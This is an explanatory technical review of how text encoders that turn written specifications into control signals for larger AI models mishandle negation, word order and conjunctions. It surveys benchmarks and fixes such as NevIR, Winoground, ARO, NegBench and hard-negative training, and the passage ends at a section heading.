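# Negation, Word Order and Conjunction Errors in Text Encoders That Specify AI Behavior

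## How a text encoder turns a written specification into behavior

A text encoder is a model that turns text into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers that other software can compare or compute with. Search and clustering tools use text encoders to find passages about the same thing. A newer use is to control a larger AI model. Someone writes a specification, which describes in ordinary language how the larger model should behave. A text encoder, usually much smaller than that model, turns the specification into a vector. Other software then uses the vector to compute a change to the larger model's weights, activations, reward or permissions, without ever giving the model the text itself.

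Suppose a shop manager writes the specification "Do not give refunds after 30 days" for a customer-service model. The encoder splits the sentence into tokens, computes a vector for each token and merges these into a single vector. A second network computes a small set of weight changes from that vector, and the shop loads them into its model. When a customer asks for a refund on a kettle bought 45 days ago, the model declines. If the encoder produced the same vector for "Give refunds after 30 days," the weight changes would also be the same, and the customer would get the same answer under either policy.

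### From a sentence to one vector

Tokens are the words and word fragments in an encoder's fixed vocabulary. The refund rule has about seven, one per word. Nearly all current encoders are transformers, a type of network that gives each token a starting vector and updates it layer by layer with information from the other tokens. The vector for "give" is therefore different when "not" comes before it, so "not" can affect more than its own position.

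EmbeddingGemma, an open encoder from Google with 308 million parameters, is a typical small model. Its 24 transformer layers produce a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The encoder averages these vectors, and two linear maps expand the average to 3,072 numbers and then reduce it to 768. The result is the text's embedding (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*).

The averaging step is one kind of pooling, which reduces many token vectors to one. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three pooling rules: the output at a special first token, the mean, and the largest value in each coordinate. The mean gives every token the same direct weight, so "not" supplies one seventh of the average for the refund rule and one two-hundredth for a 200-token policy. "Not" can also affect the average indirectly through what it passed to neighboring tokens in earlier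 layers.

A mean also discards how the token vectors spread around it, so two quite different sets of token vectors can have nearly the same average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this collapse happens, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The older language model BERT averaged 0.396, and GTE-base, an encoder fine-tuned from BERT, averaged 0.018. Most of the fine-tuned encoders they tested collapsed less than their starting models, though one collapsed more. These results are reassuring about pooling in general, but they provide little evidence about two sentences that differ by one "not", because the test pairs were random Wikipedia texts, nearly all on unrelated subjects.

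Reimers and Gurevych encoded each sentence as a single vector to make comparisons faster. A cross-encoder, a network that takes two texts at once and can compare them word by word, needs about 50 million runs and 65 hours to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Encoding each sentence once and comparing the vectors takes about five seconds. In a control system, a single vector of fixed length is also a convenient input for the next network.

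The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: sim(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Encoders learn their geometry mostly through contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For a text q whose right partner is p, in a batch of candidates p₁ to p_N, the basic loss is

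−log [ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the nearest rivals count. The loss falls when q moves towards p and away from the other candidates. It rewards the encoder only for distinctions that the candidates in the batch require, and in a random batch the wrong candidates are mostly about something else, so the topic is enough to reject them. Developers can add hard negatives, wrong candidates that resemble the right one. EmbeddingGemma's training used them only in its final stage of 20 billion tokens, after a stage of 314 billion tokens without them.

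CLIP is the best-known product of this method outside plain text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that each image and its caption have nearby vectors in one embedding space. The base-size text encoder has 63 million parameters. It takes at most 76 tokens and uses its output at the end-of-text token as the vector for the whole text.

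### From the vector to behavior

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, write the process as a chain of functions. In slightly more general letters:

z = g(s)

c = h(z)

behavior = M(x; c)

Here s is the specification, g is the text encoder and z is the embedding. The function h computes the control signal c, which is whatever acts on the larger model M, and x is M's ordinary input, such as the message about the kettle.

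One common control signal is a LoRA adapter, a small change to a model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A system can also swap adapters while keeping the large model in memory.

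Engineers normally train an adapter on examples, but a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can produce one directly. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the term for networks that generated the weights of image and sequence models, well before anyone applied the idea to large language models. The same approach can produce a steering vector, which the software adds to the model's internal activations at a chosen layer to shift the output without changing the weights.

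Engineers attach encoders to larger models at five main points:

- Generating weights: a hypernetwork turns an embedded description into an adapter, as in the system of Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, which needs a single forward pass per task description.
- Generating a steering vector: a network turns a written request such as "output using C/C++ programming syntax" into an activation change, as Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, do.
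- Scoring reward: an encoder such as CLIP compares the embedded instruction with an embedded image of what an agent has done, and the similarity becomes the agent's training reward.
- Conditioning a robot policy: the network that outputs a robot's movements takes the embedded command as an input next to the camera image.
- Approving or blocking a text: a gate compares the embeddings of two texts and lets an action proceed if their cosine clears a fixed threshold.

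Text-to-LoRA uses gte-large-en-v1.5, an off-the-shelf embedding model, as the encoder and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the larger model, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI. Applications have since multiplied. *vSFT* (2026) lists generators that turn documents, code repositories and written skills for agents into adapters, and adds one that works from a supervisor's spoken-style feedback. Some encoders are larger. Sun and colleagues' hypernetwork is a shortened copy of the model it steers, and in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) a frozen language model encodes the text and then receives the adapter itself. A larger encoder may well give a better z, but the logic of the chain stays the same.

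If two specifications s₁ and s₂ have the same embedding, g(s₁) = g(s₂), then h(g(s₁)) = h(g(s₂)), and M(x; c) is the same under both specifications for every input x. This holds whatever M's size and skill. A more capable M may guess better what shops usually want, but it makes the same guess for both specifications. The result also holds when h takes in the user's input, as in Sun and colleagues' best variant, because identical z and identical x give identical c. Giving M the specification by a second route, for instance in its prompt, avoids the problem.

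Two different specifications can get exactly the same embedding. An encoder that averages fixed word vectors, with no transformer layers to mix in context, gives "let the manager overrule the agent" and "let the agent overrule the manager" the same embedding because averaging ignores word order. If software cuts a specification off at CLIP's 76 tokens, two versions that differ only in a later clause also get the same embedding. A modern transformer nearly always gives two different short sentences different vectors, but the practical problem is that those vectors are often very close.

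### Close and lost

Closeness has a simple measure. Systems usually scale embeddings to length 1, and for unit vectors u and v

|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

so the distance between them is √(2(1 − cosine)). Identical directions give 0, right angles about 1.41 and opposite directions 2. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a production guard on an instruction to withhold a study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness, and on an edited version that says to administer it. The cosine was 0.9608. The distance is therefore √0.0784, or 0.28, for two orders that would have a clinician do opposite things.

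Whether an embedding distance of 0.28 is too small depends on h. If h changes smoothly, there is a constant L such that |h(z₁) − h(z₂)| ≤ L |z₁ − z₂| for all embeddings. The two control signals can then be at most 0.28 apart if L = 1 and at most 28 apart if L = 100, and the second limit rules out very little. A trained h can be especially sensitive to changes in the direction that matters. For example, if reversals always shift the embedding along some direction d, a single layer that multiplies the d-component by 50 makes the small difference large. M may amplify it further.

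Two conditions must hold for this to work. First, the training data must contain pairs whose embeddings nearly coincide but whose correct behaviors differ. Otherwise, the loss does not train h to amplify the small difference between the embeddings. Second, the shift must be consistent. If harmless rewording moves embeddings along d as much as a reversal does, h amplifies that noise along with the signal.

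Two specifications are close when their embeddings differ slightly, and a distinction between them is lost when no function h can recover it from the embedding z. Cosine similarity measures closeness, so a high value is a sign that a distinction may be lost but doesn't prove it.

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, pairing each image with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". On three synthetic datasets, the correct caption had the higher cosine similarity to the image 50 to 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance. They then trained linear probes, classifiers that use only weighted sums of an embedding's coordinates, to name a given object's attribute from the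 text embedding alone. The probes were right 99 to 100 percent of the time on combinations absent from training.

Chance on that task is 12 to 25 percent, but that baseline is too low. The researchers also trained a text encoder to list attributes without assigning them to objects, and probes on its embeddings still reached 85 percent. The gap between 85 and nearly 100 percent is a better measure of what CLIP's text encoder keeps. They also showed that one linear transformation of the text embeddings, about the simplest possible h, improves the matching of captions to images. In this case the information was already in z, but cosine similarity didn't reflect it.

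Their experiments did not include negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that general-purpose embeddings already contain information about negation but give it too little weight, and that re-weighting the coordinates can correct this.

Researchers often measure how well a score separates two groups with AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank negative cases higher. For cosine similarity, the positive cases would be pairs of texts that agree and the negative cases pairs that conflict. Frias found values from 0.440 to 0.815 for nine encoder configurations on the same sets of pairs, so the choice of encoder matters a good deal.

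Those pairs were matched for lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common. The usual measure is token Jaccard, the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts combined. The rule "Do not give refunds after 30 days" and its reversal, "Give refunds after 30 days", share five of seven tokens, or 0.71. The paraphrase "Refuse to return money once a month has passed" keeps the rule's meaning but shares none of its words. A similarity score that tracks wording will therefore place the reversal closer to the rule than the paraphrase is, and researchers who don't control for overlap can mistake this for a deeper property of the encoder.

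### Three kinds of failure

The natural way to test this is with a minimal pair, two texts that differ by one small edit but have different meanings. Three kinds of edit cause most of the problems for written specifications.

The first is negation, as in the refund rule and its reversal. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested encoders that match text to sound, comparing how far the embedding moved when a query was edited to reverse whether a sound is present and when it was edited to replace one sound with another. Averaged over five versions of CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, the reversal moved the embedding 0.30 times as far as the replacement, with distance measured as one minus the cosine. For a newer model, WAVE-7B, the ratio was 0.12.

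"Let the manager overrule the agent" and "Let the agent overrule the manager" use the same words, so their token Jaccard similarity is 1, and only word order shows who has authority over whom. Researchers call it bag-of-words behavior when a model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words or concepts. Such a model lacks binding, the ability to keep track of which attribute or role belongs to which object.

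Errors with conjunctions and exceptions are different because the encoder can lose one part of a specification and keep the rest. For example, "Refuse refunds after 30 days and log every request, unless the item is faulty" contains two instructions and an exception. If the embedding captures little beyond "refuse late refunds", the model will pass a casual check because it does refuse late refunds. But it will also refuse them for faulty items, and it won't log the requests.

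## What embedding models do with negation

Early tests of negation used masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. Many text encoders descend from these models. In 2020 Ettinger gave BERT pairs such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT mostly ignored the "not", according to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes similar failures in two other language models, ELMo and Transformer-XL, which Kassner and Schütze tested in 2020.

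Much larger models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent large language models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 percent of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", such as "Madrid". These models generate text rather than embeddings, but developers now build many encoders from models like them.

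Sentence encoders can give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. Blagec and colleagues found in 2019 that negated sentences and antonym pairs had average cosines close to 1, higher than pairs with very similar meanings. Frias warns that shared wording may explain much of that ordering. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example that is less open to this objection because it compares two tiny edits to the same long sentence, which is about grants that "may be available". Under SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, adding "very well" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. This is only one sentence, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

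### General-purpose encoders

Cao tested eight "universal" text encoders with 109 to 560 million parameters. Developers train these encoders on many kinds of text pairs so that one model can serve search, clustering and classification. One of the eight is gte-large-en-v1.5, the encoder in Text-to-LoRA. Two older sentence encoders served as baselines.

One of Cao's examples is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. With gte-large-en-v1.5, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.86 with this paraphrase but 0.95 with the headline's negation.

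Cao built a simple test of this kind from sentence pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher for similarity, using software to add or delete a verbal negation in one sentence of each pair. The encoder passes if it places the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its altered version. SemAntoNeg is a harder test that combines negation with antonyms. The encoder must pick the one candidate out of three that keeps the original meaning, which requires, for instance, matching "open" with "not closed".

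| Encoder | Simple negation, % right (chance 50) | SemAntoNeg, % right (chance 33) | SemAntoNeg after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 79.3 | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 74.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 75.1 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 80.9 |
| e5-base-v2 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 72.1 |
| e5-large-v2 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 77.0 |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 76.4 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
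| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 83.6 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (baseline) | 71.5 | 32.1 | 45.7 |
| all-roberta-large-v1 (baseline) | 73.8 | 35.5 | 47.3 |

Even on simple negation, a typical universal encoder places a sentence closer to its negation than to a close paraphrase about one time in four. On SemAntoNeg, the two older encoders do no better than guessing.

Part of the trouble is that people rate sentence pairs for the standard benchmark on a similarity scale that is mostly about topic and detail. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic and nearly the same words. Cao compared each sentence's negation with partner sentences from different bands of these human ratings. The encoders placed the negation closer to the original than a partner rated below 0.2 in 99 percent of cases, which is reasonable because the negation is about the same thing. Against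 partners rated 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52 percent of cases, so the encoders treat a negated sentence as a rough equivalent of the original. This is a problem for a system that has to carry out refund rules, though it suits a search engine, where someone looking for those rules probably wants every passage about refunds.

Cao's remedy leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each coordinate of the embedding counts. Take a text T, its paraphrase P and its negation N, with embeddings t, p and n of length 1. Coordinate k contributes

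vₖ = tₖpₖ − tₖnₖ

and the sum over all coordinates is cos(T, P) − cos(T, N), which should be positive. A coordinate contributes a lot when the paraphrase agrees with the original on it and the negation doesn't. Cao averages vₖ over a set of training examples, divides by the largest average to get v̄ₖ, and computes the weight

wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a·v̄ⱼ)

where a sets how strongly the weights favor negation. With a = 0, every coordinate counts equally. The software multiplies each embedding by these weights before it computes a cosine.

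This raised the eight encoders' accuracy on the simple test by 4.7 points on average, while the correlation of their scores with human ratings fell by one point. On SemAntoNeg, weights learned from 200 training examples raised accuracy by 14.5 points, and weights learned from 1,000 examples (the last column of the table) raised it by 16. Weights learned from the simple test raised SemAntoNeg accuracy by only 2.4 points. Either double negation depends on different coordinates from a plain "not", or some of the larger gain comes from fitting SemAntoNeg's sentence style.

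Cao recommends the weighted embedding for tasks that depend on negation and the original one for everything else. A hypernetwork that reads specifications must detect both a rule's topic, such as refunds, and any negation that reverses the rule. The original embedding may be enough for both. Multiplying coordinates by fixed weights is a linear operation, so the first layer of h could learn it alongside whatever it needs for the topic, provided its training data contains rules and their reversals.

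Cao also tested three encoders built from large language models. On SemAntoNeg, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.8 percent, better than any of the smaller encoders, while SFR-Embedding-2_R, also built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored only 58.5 percent.

### Ranking passages that differ by a negation

*NevIR* (2023) introduced a stricter test for search. Each item has two passages that differ in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked", and one query for each passage. A model passes an item only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, which random ranking does 25 percent of the time. Many encoders score far below that because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first for both queries and so always gets one wrong.

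Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. People get every pair right.

| How the model works | Model | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Compares word counts | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| One vector per text | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1% |
| One vector per text | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 19.0% |
| One vector per text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
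| One vector per text | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reads query and passage together | bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 43.5% |
| Reads query and passage together | jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | 65.2% |
| Large language model reads both passages | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Large language model reads both passages | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The Jina model has 278 million parameters, far fewer than GritLM's 7 billion, so reading the two texts together seems to matter more than size. Training matters too, since GritLM and one version of Promptriever, an encoder that takes written instructions, both start from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, yet Promptriever scored only 19.7 percent. A single negation score may be a poor basis for choosing an encoder for a control system, because gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the best encoder on SemAntoNeg, scores below chance here.

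*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the newest re-run, placed the NevIR passages in full lists of search results, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A ranking that combined embeddings with word matching got 10.8 percent of pairs right. Reordering the top 20 results with the BGE model in the table raised this to 43.4 percent, and reordering with Qwen3-14B, a large language model, raised it to 59.0 percent. The remaining errors included ties. For 27 percent of queries, Qwen gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest, which its instructions reserved for passages that explicitly satisfied the query.

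Newer encoders still handle negation poorly in natural text. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model edit about 63,000 documents to reverse one claim in each. When the edit changed less than 2 percent of the document, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of pairs and a recent Jina encoder in 56 percent. BM25, a classic word-matching formula, did so in 84 percent. The queries named only a topic, so neither version was the right answer, and BM25's scores may simply reflect the changed words. Its result is therefore not evidence that it understands negation. The typical gap between the two versions' scores, about 0.01 for both encoders, is more informative.

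Wu and Zhang (2026), in *When Direction Matters*, report much better results when the instruction is blunt. They wrote instructions to include one feature and exclude another, then swapped the two features while keeping the words the same. A model had to rank two documents correctly under all four versions of the instruction, which would happen 6 percent of the time by chance. Six single-vector encoders did so for 80 to 100 percent of the items, and for 45 to 100 percent when the wording was more natural. GritLM scored 96 percent on the blunt version and Promptriever 100, although both do poorly on NevIR. Current encoders can evidently follow "include" and "exclude" when the words are next to short feature names. They are much less reliable when the negation is a small part of an ordinary passage, and many written policies are closer to such passages than to the blunt instructions.

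Low scores on these tests could mean that the embedding has lost the negation or merely that cosine similarity gives it too little weight. Sahoo and Sasidharan (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, favor the first reading. Their embedding-based searches for contradicting biomedical evidence mostly failed, and they concluded that negation was indistinguishable in the vector space. *NSFL* (2026) is evidence against so strong a conclusion. Its method takes the score S of a document d for the negated query q₂ and adds the change from the affirmative query q₁:

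S(q₂, d) + [S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)] = 2S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

This doubles the effect of the negation and raised the share of NevIR pairs ranked correctly by 19 to 25 points. The embeddings must have held some trace of the negation, or there would have been nothing to amplify. However, the method needs an affirmative version of each query, so a system that receives only "Do not give refunds after 30 days" would have to write one.

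### Negated captions

Image-text encoders handle negation worse. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples from photographs, video, X-rays and synthetic images. One task is to find an image from a caption that also mentions something absent, such as "a beach with no people". On COCO, a standard set of photographs, CLIP put the right image in its top five for 54.8 percent of ordinary captions and 48.0 percent of negated ones.

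The other main task is multiple choice. The model chooses one of four captions for an image, and the correct caption may state that an object is present, that one is absent, or both. CLIP got 39 percent right on COCO, where chance is 25 percent. On VOC2007, another set of photographs, it got 82 percent right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3 percent when it was negative.

A score of 3 percent is lower than guessing would produce, because of how CLIP compares texts with images. Suppose a photo shows a person and no motorbike. The correct caption is "This image does not include a motorbike", and one wrong option is "This image does not include a person". If the text embedding mostly reflects the nouns, the wrong caption matches the photo better because the photo shows a person. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models often choose the wrong caption in this way. Larger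 versions of CLIP did no better.

The researchers then generated about 30 million captions that mention absent objects and trained CLIP further on them. The share of negated captions for which it found the right image rose from 48.0 to 57.8 percent. But training on the same images with their ordinary captions raised it to 54.5 percent, so only about a third of the gain came from negation. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the negated captions helped, because ordinary captions lowered accuracy from 39.2 to 34.7 percent, while negated ones raised it to 47.3. Adding multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy further, to 54.4 percent, but reduced the image-search score for negated captions from 57.8 to 51.9 percent.

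LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna, did much better than CLIP on the multiple-choice task. Since its image encoder comes from CLIP, the improvement probably comes from how it processes the text. The comparison is imperfect because LLaVA receives all four captions at once, whereas CLIP scores each one separately. Using a language model also doesn't solve the problem completely. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on two-choice questions about images and found that accuracy dropped substantially when the questions were negated. As models got larger, accuracy first fell and then rose.

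Audio encoders handle negation like CLIP does. In *The Sound of Absence*, recordings with a sound still scored higher, on average, than recordings without it when the query ruled that sound out.

For a control system, it matters more whether the text embedding encodes the negation at all. Alhamoud and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of affirmative and negated captions in two dimensions, and the two groups overlapped, whereas a text-only sentence encoder separated them clearly. But a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of an embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the difference directly in an image-text encoder by subtracting the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was 31 percent as long as a typical embedding and pointed in a similar direction across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. This is encouraging because h can amplify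 the negation only if its direction is consistent, but these were short phrases, and a policy may be several sentences long.

*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that a single text embedding can only dilute a negated concept, not reject it. This describes current encoders, but it is too strong as a general limit. A text vector with a negative component in a concept's direction has a lower dot product with images that contain the concept. The argument also concerns comparisons with images, whereas a hypernetwork can apply any function it learns to the text embedding.

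### Why the signal is weak

The scarcity of explicit negation in CLIP's training data is a good explanation for its errors, and it is the one Alhamoud and colleagues give. People who caption photographs seldom mention what is missing from them. Negation is more common in ordinary text. Tan and Blanco cite counts that found it in 28 percent of sentences in books, 27 percent in conversation, 13 percent in biomedical papers and about 9 percent in Wikipedia. A text encoder's underlying language model has therefore trained on a great deal of negation before anyone trains it to produce embeddings.

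Much of the problem may arise in that later training. Van den Elsen and colleagues note that many of the weaker encoders in their test were trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries that contains very little negation. The contrastive loss adds to the problem. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, point out that this loss pushes apart texts with different content, while a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. When the encoder can reject the other candidates in a batch by topic alone, detecting a "not" does not reduce the loss.

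*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to another, older cause, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. "Allow" and "forbid" appear in similar sentences, so a model that learns from context gives them similar vectors.

More data with negation helps only if it is varied. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions from a fixed template, learned to separate negated captions from affirmative ones. But in Alhamoud and colleagues' tests, it gave nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, whatever the object. A specification encoder with this fault would represent that something is forbidden but not what. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data only partly explains negation errors, and that the way models define and compare matching images and texts also has to change.

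### "Not", "un-", antonyms and double negation

English has many ways to negate, and a specification may use several of them. Petcu and colleagues distinguish five:

- Words such as "not", "no" and "none" that negate a clause or phrase.
- Exclusions such as "besides" and "except".
- Prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less".
- Words with a negative meaning of their own, such as "refuse" and "deny".
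- Pairs of opposites such as "fast" and "slow", in which neither word is negative by itself.

Among the explicit forms, "not" seems to produce the strongest negation signal. *Similarity Is Not Logic* measured how well several phrasings aligned with the negation signal in an image-text encoder. "Not a X" scored 0.65, "without a X" 0.59, "lacking a X" 0.55 and "no X" 0.53. The signal is present in all four, and the scores differ only modestly.

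Negative prefixes don't appear to be especially hard. Tan and Blanco trained BERT-large to answer questions about passages with negation. It was right 47.0 percent of the time for prefixes and suffixes, 46.9 percent for single words such as "not", and 44.6 percent for phrases such as "no longer". Extra training on prefixes and suffixes also improved accuracy more than the same amount of training on single words. Variety may be one reason, since their data had 167 different words with a negative prefix or suffix, while "not" alone made up 42 percent of the single-word examples.

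A sentence that contradicts another by using an antonym can be as close to it in embedding space as a plain negation. Truong and colleagues used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agrees with the original. Replacing "do not give refunds" with "refuse refunds" may therefore do little to separate a rule from its opposite.

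The worst results are for double negation and for negation combined with antonyms. On Cao's simple test, the universal encoders scored a little over halfway from chance to perfect. On SemAntoNeg they got less than two fifths of the way, and the older encoders did no better than chance. The evidence on "except" comes from queries that exclude an item. In Truong and colleagues' tests, all-mpnet-base-v2 ranked the right document first for 69 percent of these queries, where chance is 50 percent. These results come from different encoders and tasks, so only the difficulty of double negation is reasonably clear. For an encoder of this kind, "Answer every valid complaint" is a better rule than "Never leave a valid complaint unanswered".

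## Word order and roles in sentence and image-text encoders

"The agent reports the user" and "The user reports the agent" differ only in word order. Most of the evidence on whether encoders use that order comes from models that match text with images, because a picture shows which of two captions is right.

### Captions that share every word

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 image-text models on 400 hand-made examples. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four pairings of caption and image. It passes the text test if the right caption outscores the wrong one for both images, and the image test if the right image outscores the wrong one for both captions. It passes the group test if it passes both of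 these. Random scores would pass the text and image tests 25 percent of the time each. They would pass the group test 16.7 percent of the time, because both right pairings must outscore both wrong ones, which happens in one sixth of the possible orderings.

People passed the text, image and group tests 89.5, 88.5 and 85.5 percent of the time, respectively. CLIP passed them 30.8, 10.5 and 8.0 percent of the time. The best model on the text test passed it 38 percent of the time, and no model beat chance on the image or group test.

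CLIP's image result is well below chance, which is what very close text embeddings would produce. Let t₀ and t₁ be the embeddings of the two captions, and v₀ and v₁ those of their images. To choose the right image both times, CLIP needs

t₀·(v₀ − v₁) > 0 and t₁·(v₀ − v₁) < 0

If t₀ and t₁ are nearly equal, so are the two products, which then usually have the same sign. CLIP then picks the same image for both captions and fails, just as a search encoder fails NevIR by ranking the same passage first for both queries. Similar images cause the equivalent problem in the text test. When both images came from one series of photographs, CLIP passed that test only 8.7 percent of the time.

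CLIP's results also vary with the kind of swap. It passed the text test for 81 percent of a group of 26 examples, many of them very short, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". A swap like this changes which word is the verb, so the two captions mention different things and a model can pass without tracking roles. When the swap moved words such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, CLIP passed 23 percent of the time, slightly below chance.

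### The bag-of-words tests

Some Winoground examples also require common sense or knowledge of the world, so a low score is hard to interpret. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (attribution, relation and order), a larger and narrower benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation and attribution tests, a model is given part of a photograph and chooses between the correct caption and one with two elements swapped. In the order tests, it chooses between a caption and four scrambled versions.

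| Test | Example of a wrong caption | Chance, % | CLIP, % right | CLIP after hard-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, spatial | "the tree is behind the dog" | 50 | 56 | 66 |
| Relation, verbs | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50 | 61 | 86 |
| Attribution | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50 | 62 | 71 |
| Order, COCO captions | scrambled caption | 20 | 46 | 86 |
| Order, Flickr30k captions | scrambled caption | 20 | 59 | 91 |

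CLIP does little better than guessing on relations. It was right 49 percent of the time for "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up about two thirds of the relation cases. These two hardly lower the spatial average, because it gives every relation equal weight. Another image-text model, BLIP, was right on 88 percent of attribution cases but only 56 percent of verb cases. An encoder that assigns colors to the right objects may still confuse who is doing what to whom.

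Word order has some effect on CLIP's embeddings, so "bag of words" slightly overstates the problem. A model that ignored order completely would give a caption and its scrambled versions the same score and would be right about 20 percent of the time on the order tests. CLIP does clearly better, but the effect of order is too weak, or too poorly matched to the image, for it to get most relations right.

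The researchers also measured how much ordinary image search depends on word order. They shuffled the words in every COCO test caption and ran the search again. CLIP found the right caption for 50.3 percent of images with the original captions and for 34.1 percent with the shuffled ones. It lost about a third of its correct matches, which is too many to call marginal, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues do for losses of this kind. But CLIP was choosing among the captions of 5,000 images, so it can clearly make most of its correct matches from the words alone, without their order.

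Their explanation is the same one that applies to "not". A random batch rarely contains both "the horse is eating the grass" and its reversal, so learning word order does little to reduce the contrastive loss. The researchers also cite a 2021 experiment by Tejankar and colleagues, who trained an image-text model on unordered words instead of captions and found it classified images nearly as well.

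Their remedy is to put the missing rivals into the batch as hard negatives. Software makes a wrong version of each caption by swapping two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or similar elements. For an image v whose right caption is t, the loss becomes

−log [ exp(sim(v, t)/τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(sim(v, tⱼ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(v, t′ⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where the tⱼ are the captions in the batch and the t′ⱼ are their swapped versions. The second sum is new. Because it includes the swapped version of t, the model can no longer reach a low loss by matching words. The batch also includes photographs that CLIP considers similar to each other, with their captions.

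The researchers fine-tuned the base-size CLIP on COCO in this way and named the result NegCLIP. It improved on all the ARO tests (last column of the table) and lost little on ordinary image classification.

But the gains were uneven. Accuracy on "wearing" rose from 47 to 99 percent, while accuracy on "to the left of" and "to the right of" stayed at about 50 percent. A model can get "wearing" right by preferring the plausible caption, since a person wearing a shirt is plausible and the reverse is not. Fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions, without any hard negatives, had already raised accuracy on "wearing" to 88 percent. With left and right, both captions are usually plausible. CLIP's image encoder may also record left and right poorly, in which case no change to the text would help.

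### Odd captions and harmless rewordings

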